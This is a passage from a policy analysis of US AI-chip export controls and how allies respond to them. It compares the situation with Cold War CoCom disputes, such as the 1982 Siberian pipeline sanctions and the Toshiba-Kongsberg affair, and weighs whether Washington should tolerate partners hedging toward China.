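The two acts could affect partners differently. Location checks might let BIS treat an honest Malaysian buyer better than a smuggler, which would weaken the case for requiring licences from a whole country. But every buyer would also know that its hardware reports its location to an American company, and some governments would fear that a remote off switch might come next. The AI Overwatch Act mainly concerns sales to adversaries. If Congress used it to stop the H200 sales, allies would have less reason to complain of a double standard.

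### What allies conceded under CoCom

The United States had similar arguments with its partners during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on trade with communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty, but its members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods and enforced them through their own laws. A government could ask for an exception to sell a listed item, but any other member could block it.

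CoCom did not stop allies from putting their own trade first. During the Korean War, its members adopted a longer list of banned goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 despite American objections, and most of the others soon followed. The United States kept its near-total embargo on China for another fourteen years.

#### The 1982 pipeline dispute

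In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply the compressor stations, many with turbines that used General Electric parts or designs. In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign manufacturers using American licences, even for contracts they had already signed.

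The European governments refused to go along. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to honour the contracts, although Margaret Thatcher was one of Reagan's closest allies. Washington punished several of the companies by cutting them off from American oil and gas technology. European leaders complained that Reagan was still letting American farmers sell grain to the Soviet Union, after ending the embargo on those sales in 1981.

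Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen CoCom's controls and to coordinate their export credits. On the same day, the French government denied being part of any such agreement. The allies had conceded a study and some tightening of controls, but they did not give up the trade that Washington had tried to stop. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline and Western Europe bought the gas.

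#### Toshiba and Kongsberg

American pressure achieved more in a case where companies had broken rules that their own governments accepted. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computerised controls. CoCom restricted the machines, but Toshiba Machine obtained a Japanese export licence by describing them as a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985.

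The case became public in 1987. American officials said the machines would help the Soviet Union build quieter submarines, although Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the Toshiba and Kongsberg groups. The milder law that Congress passed in 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred the two parent companies from most US government contracts.

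Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more officials to check licences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Norway also tightened its law. Both governments could give Washington much of what it wanted without changing their view of which exports should be legal.

#### Where the comparison fails

The pipeline and Toshiba Machine disputes suggest that allies will accept pressure to enforce a rule they have agreed to, but resist American restrictions on trade they consider legitimate. ASML's service contracts are closer to the pipeline case, because Dutch law permits them. Sending Nvidia servers to China with false paperwork is closer to the Toshiba Machine case, and Malaysia and Singapore have acted against that kind of smuggling.

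Washington controls supply more tightly now than it did in 1982, when European companies could build most of the pipeline equipment themselves and a French company could make the crucial turbine parts. Today's chip buyers have no adequate substitute for Nvidia, and the foreign direct product rule covers almost every advanced chip, so a blocking order like Britain's would not get processors to a Malaysian data centre.

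China also matters much more to these countries than the Soviet Union did to Western Europe. It buys their exports, owns companies on their territory and can withhold rare earths. CoCom's members relied on American troops to protect them from the country they were restricting, which is not true of Malaysia, Indonesia or Kazakhstan. Members could also block changes to CoCom's lists, while Singapore had no comparable say over the November rule.

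The H200 sales have a closer precedent in CoCom's history. In the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions to the lists than any other member, which made it hard to refuse European requests.

### Whether to tolerate hedging

Those who favour a harder line argue that tolerating hedging gives China technology and raises the costs of restraint for everyone else, since competitors take the sales they give up. A partner that keeps Chinese investors, engineers and data-centre tenants also creates more ways for technology to leak, and officials in Washington will discover only some of them. A coalition that demands nothing may attract many members but restrict very little. The suspension of the ownership rule and the year of unclear chip licensing also show that lenient policies can be hard to reverse once companies have invested.

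Opponents of an ultimatum think it would encourage the hedging it is meant to stop. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but warns that many governments already fear depending too much on the United States and doubt that Trump's policies will last. A country that broke with China to satisfy one administration could lose both its Chinese suppliers and its American privileges under the next. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, similarly argues that states are trying to manage several dependencies at once, from minerals to legal standards, rather than join a side.

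Both arguments have some support, because they are partly about different kinds of hedging. The concern about leaks is strongest for chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing, where a single Chinese customer can gain what US rules are meant to deny it. It is much weaker for WAICO membership, which transfers no American technology. Kazakhstan could leave WAICO and keep all its Chinese suppliers. The draft letter would therefore have used up American goodwill on the least dangerous tie.

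The fear that American pressure will backfire is most convincing when a partner cannot tell how to satisfy Washington. The June order on Anthropic's models had this problem, and so does the new licence requirement for Singapore. However, governments did not abandon American technology after the June order. Huawei's limited output leaves most of them with little choice for now, so they may resent an American threat and still obey it. The effect on their long-term spending could take years to appear.

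Malaysia may be an early test, since it was already considering Huawei's chips for a state project when BIS imposed the licence requirement. BIS could make Malaysia less likely to choose Huawei by publishing the conditions for getting off the list of five and removing the first country that meets them.
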